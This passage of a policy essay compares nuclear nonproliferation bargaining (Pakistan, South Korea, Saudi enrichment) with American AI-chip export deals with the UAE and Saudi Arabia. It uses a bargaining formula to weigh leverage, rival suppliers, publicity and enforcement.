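Fear made Pakistan hard to persuade. It lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in December 1971. Within weeks its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists and told them to build a nuclear bomb, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the work more urgent. The United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan and cut off its own aid to the country in 1979, but neither step stopped the enrichment programme.

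American offers did not stop Pakistan's nuclear programme either. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter proposed $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration then provided $3.2 billion over six years. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again, and Pakistan followed within weeks, although President Clinton had offered it aid and aircraft not to test.

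In the formula, S was very large, and T never included what Pakistan most wanted, a reliable guarantee against India. But the aid of the 1980s is a poor test of how much money would have been enough, because Washington gave it mainly for help against the Soviet Union and for years chose not to press the nuclear issue. Pakistan had domestic motives too, since the bomb was popular and no government could easily have abandoned it.

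South Korea and Taiwan also feared powerful neighbours, yet both gave up work that could have led to nuclear weapons. In the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, a specialist on nuclear exports credits American influence with keeping both, and the UAE, from making sensitive nuclear fuel. Each depended on the United States for its defence, so Washington could threaten to withdraw protection that mattered more to it than the programme. A frightened state can therefore be easy to bargain with if the supplier is also its protector. Even then, the bargain may not last. The United States, for example, dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment in 2025.

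China has no such protector, and it has a large chip industry. When the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, Beijing offered no concessions to regain access. It put money into domestic suppliers, partly through a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) created in 2024, and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In 2025 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. If Beijing had wanted only the economic benefits of AI, it would have let companies buy as many of the chips as they could.

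China had been funding self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2014, so the American controls strengthened an existing policy. The controls were also an attempt to slow China down without its consent, and Washington never offered it a deal in return for limits on AI. The Chinese case also shows that a cut-off can itself raise S. Once a supplier has used its position against a customer, that customer and other governments that see it happen have better reason to fear dependence.

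### Offers from rival suppliers

A ruler who cares about results at home has little reason to care who supplies the chips. Suppose China offered chips that provided 60 per cent of D, with no conditions. The ruler in the top row would get 6 units from them, twice what independence is worth to him, and the most the United States could demand from him would fall from 4 units to 1. The fearful ruler would get only 1.2 units from the Chinese chips, so the offer would not change what he asks of Washington. Competition therefore weakens a supplier most when it bargains with the kind of ruler who is otherwise easiest to deal with.

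How much this matters depends on whether China can supply the chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (2025) argued that only the United States could supply high-end chips in large quantities, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited both the number and the quality of Chinese chips. But a customer that mostly runs existing models may manage with weaker chips than one that trains new models. Just Security observed that new Gulf deals tend to apply existing technology, so Chinese chips could become an acceptable substitute sooner than the gap in quality suggests.

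The Saudi nuclear negotiations are a warning against making concessions to outbid a rival that has made no offer. Supporters of the deal argued that Russia or China would otherwise step in with fewer safeguards. Both would gladly build the reactors, but the Arms Control Association points out that neither has given the kingdom enrichment technology, and that Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor. Menton likewise finds that neither has shown much interest in supplying such technology to its customers. The United States may therefore have relaxed its terms to beat a competitor that would not have matched them.

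Other states can offer protection too. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Turkey and nuclear-armed Pakistan, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026). PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* reports that Pakistan's defence minister had earlier said his country's nuclear programme "will be made available" to the kingdom if needed. These partners cannot replace American air defences, but they make an American promise of protection somewhat less valuable to Riyadh.

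### Promises that rulers and presidents leave to their successors

A ruler's stated intention may count for little once someone else is in charge. King Abdullah's government signed the Saudi memorandum of 2008, and his successor's government pursued the opposite policy. The UAE's renunciation has survived the death of one president and the accession of another, but this was a limited test because the new president, Mohamed bin Zayed, was already a leading force behind the emirate's energy policy in 2009. The form of the promise probably also helped it last, since breaking it would mean changing a law and losing American nuclear cooperation.

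A company's promise may not bind the person who controls it. Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, also controls the firm that took over its Chinese investments, according to Lawfare. American negotiators would have needed a commitment from him or the state to end Emirati investment in Chinese AI.

Gulf rulers can reply that American promises are less reliable than theirs. Mohammed bin Salman may rule for decades, which gives him a reason to protect his reputation with suppliers. The United States changed its chip policy towards the Gulf several times between January 2025 and November 2026. The Obama administration even reopened the text of the UAE's nuclear agreement, which the Bush administration had signed in January 2009, though the agreement survived.

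A ruler who doubts the supplier is willing to give up less. If the ruler in the top row expects a one-in-five chance that the United States will cut him off before he gets any benefit, the expected value of sD falls from 9 to 7.2, and he would give up at most 2.2 units instead of 4. Just Security warned in July that the chip rule for the UAE might not survive a change of leadership in Washington. G42's deadline to become an American company is April 2027, three months after the new Congress takes office.

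### Conditions that a ruler must accept in public

A ruler who uses a programme to win admiration at home loses some of that admiration if he appears to give in to foreigners. He may therefore lose little by making a concession in a private letter, but a great deal if a president announces the same concession in a speech. In the top row, if publicity raised k from 2 to 7, the ruler would go from offering 4 units to asking for 1.

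The UAE had this problem after it gave up enrichment. *Pride and pragmatism* (Carty, 2014) describes its discomfort when the United States negotiated a deal with Vietnam that did not ban enrichment. The UAE responded by turning its stricter terms into a source of status. Two weeks after the Vietnam deal was announced, the state-linked newspaper *The National* published an article by a former American regulator praising the UAE's programme as the "gold standard". Carty interprets the article as a possible reply to the double standard.

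The Saudi agreement will test that solution again. A minute attached to the UAE's agreement promises terms no less favourable than those of other Middle Eastern countries, and lets the UAE ask for changes if one of them gets better terms. The UAE could still present its renunciation of enrichment as leadership. But if Saudi Arabia began enriching uranium while the UAE could not, Emirati rulers might find the ban humiliating, and it would become harder for them to keep a concession that had required almost no sacrifice.

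In July 2026, a day after announcing the Saudi nuclear agreement, Donald Trump publicly wrote that it was "totally subject" to the kingdom joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait, and they did not publicly respond. The administration then sent Congress the original text without the condition. White House officials insist that the condition still applies, so the kingdom has avoided a public defeat, but the matter is not settled.

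Publicity can also help the supplier. A ruler who has announced the largest AI campus outside the United States needs new chips to fill it and would be embarrassed if it stood empty. American officials get more from this pressure if they let him present a condition as his own achievement. For example, the UAE could describe majority American ownership of G42 as a vote of confidence in the company, although it would be harder to call G42 a national champion.

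### Gulf money as leverage over Washington

When T is negative, the ruler pays the supplier's country, and the recipients want the payments to continue. Emirati funds own shares in leading American AI companies, while Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle all hope to earn money from the Abu Dhabi campus. These companies have good reason to oppose restrictions that might offend Abu Dhabi. A Gulf ruler's willingness to pay makes for an easy partnership at the start, but it can make it harder for the United States to enforce its conditions later.

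Just Security expects the July 2026 rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The rule also favoured MGX, which had brought business to the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule and its possible security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). This sort of influence can work without threats if officials believe that a decision in a foreign government's favour will bring in more money.

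Gulf investors' assets in the United States give them limited leverage, because the US government can freeze the assets and a hurried sale would hurt the seller. MGX's stakes are also part of Abu Dhabi's plan for income after oil, so withdrawing them would reduce the gain that makes the chips worth having. Gulf states may have more leverage from money they have only promised than from money they have invested, since they can delay it without losing anything. Likewise, the United States may have more leverage from chips it has promised than from chips it has delivered.

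Saudi nuclear purchases work in a similar way. Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* estimates that the agreement could bring American companies and their foreign partners tens of billions of dollars in business. The Arms Control Association doubts that the agreement guarantees any of it. The Bush administration also argued that nuclear cooperation with India would bring American companies business, but none has sold India a reactor since that deal became final in 2008. A government that relaxes its security terms to win exports should at least get firm orders in exchange.

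### Chips already delivered

A supplier has the most influence before delivery, and it keeps more of that influence afterwards with nuclear fuel than with chips. A power reactor typically needs fresh fuel every 18 months, although its owner can stockpile some, and American nuclear agreements let the United States demand its material back if a partner breaks certain terms. Nobody has a comparable right to reclaim a chip that G42 has bought.

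The hold on chips is weaker but does not disappear. If chips lost a third of their rental value each year, a stock that nobody replenished would keep about 30 per cent of its original value after three years. Owners also rely on American companies for spare parts and software. A ruler who wants a profitable data centre would feel the loss of value quickly, while one who wants computing power for the security services might tolerate old chips for much longer.

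A Gulf ruler could also seize chips that belong to American tenants of the country's data centres. The Arms Control Association warns of the same danger with an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which the kingdom could take over if relations broke down. Seizing a data centre would be less dangerous than seizing centrifuges, and less rewarding, because the chips would start losing value at once. It would also end American investment and probably American protection. A ruler with domestic motives would be very unlikely to accept that trade, but one who expected to lose American support anyway might.

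### Proposals for using and keeping American leverage

A 2025 Lawfare article proposed that the United States use access to chips to change what Gulf governments buy and fund. Washington could ask them to limit investment in Chinese chip and AI companies such as Zhipu, whose $400 million funding round Aramco's venture capital arm joined in 2024. It could also ask them to replace Chinese cloud services in government. At the time, Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a large data platform. The article considered a complete break with Chinese AI unrealistic.

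The formula suggests there is room for some of these requests. In the top row, k could rise from 2 to 6 before the ruler asked for payment. But the United States used little of that room in its July rule for the UAE. It has more room left with Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs licences. G42's April 2027 deadline gives American officials another chance to ask for specific commitments in return for renewal.

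The United States can impose some conditions without an agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Because the rule depends on who the customer is, it should also reach data centres in the UAE, and it would close much of the gap that critics saw in the July exemptions. The United States can therefore take back some of the leverage it has given away, but each reversal gives Gulf rulers another reason to doubt that an American concession will last.

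Another way to keep a deal attractive is to raise s, so that the dependent programme gives the ruler more of what he wants at home. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* suggests that Saudi Arabia could invest in an enrichment plant in the United States. The kingdom would get income and a place in the industry, and the United States would need less Russian fuel, while the centrifuges stayed out of Saudi territory. MGX's shares in American AI companies already work somewhat like this for Abu Dhabi. Training places and research posts for Gulf citizens would add benefits that shares cannot provide, and would cost much less than a promise of military protection.

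Lawfare also proposed that Gulf capital pay for American cloud services in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 planned to do in Kenya. The UAE would gain influence as a provider of AI, and American companies would share the cost of competing with Chinese ones. This would suit a ruler who seeks prestige abroad. But it would also give Abu Dhabi more influence over Washington, because more countries would depend on facilities it partly owns.

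Congress could make the terms harder for a single administration to waive. The Arms Control Association points out that legislators can attach conditions to nuclear exports, as they did for China when they required certification that it was meeting nonproliferation commitments. Menton wants Congress to establish whether American and Saudi officials have the same understanding of how exclusive contracts relate to enrichment. A similar law on chips could specify which customers, inspections and ownership changes qualify a Gulf company for further deliveries.

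Such a law would work best if it released chips in stages as the buyer met each condition. The United States would still have chips to withhold, and the ruler would know what he had to do to get the next shipment. Both sides would have to avoid adding demands halfway through. If Washington kept changing the conditions after Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had met them, even a ruler who had wanted AI only for income and jobs would start to value a supplier that could not cut him off.
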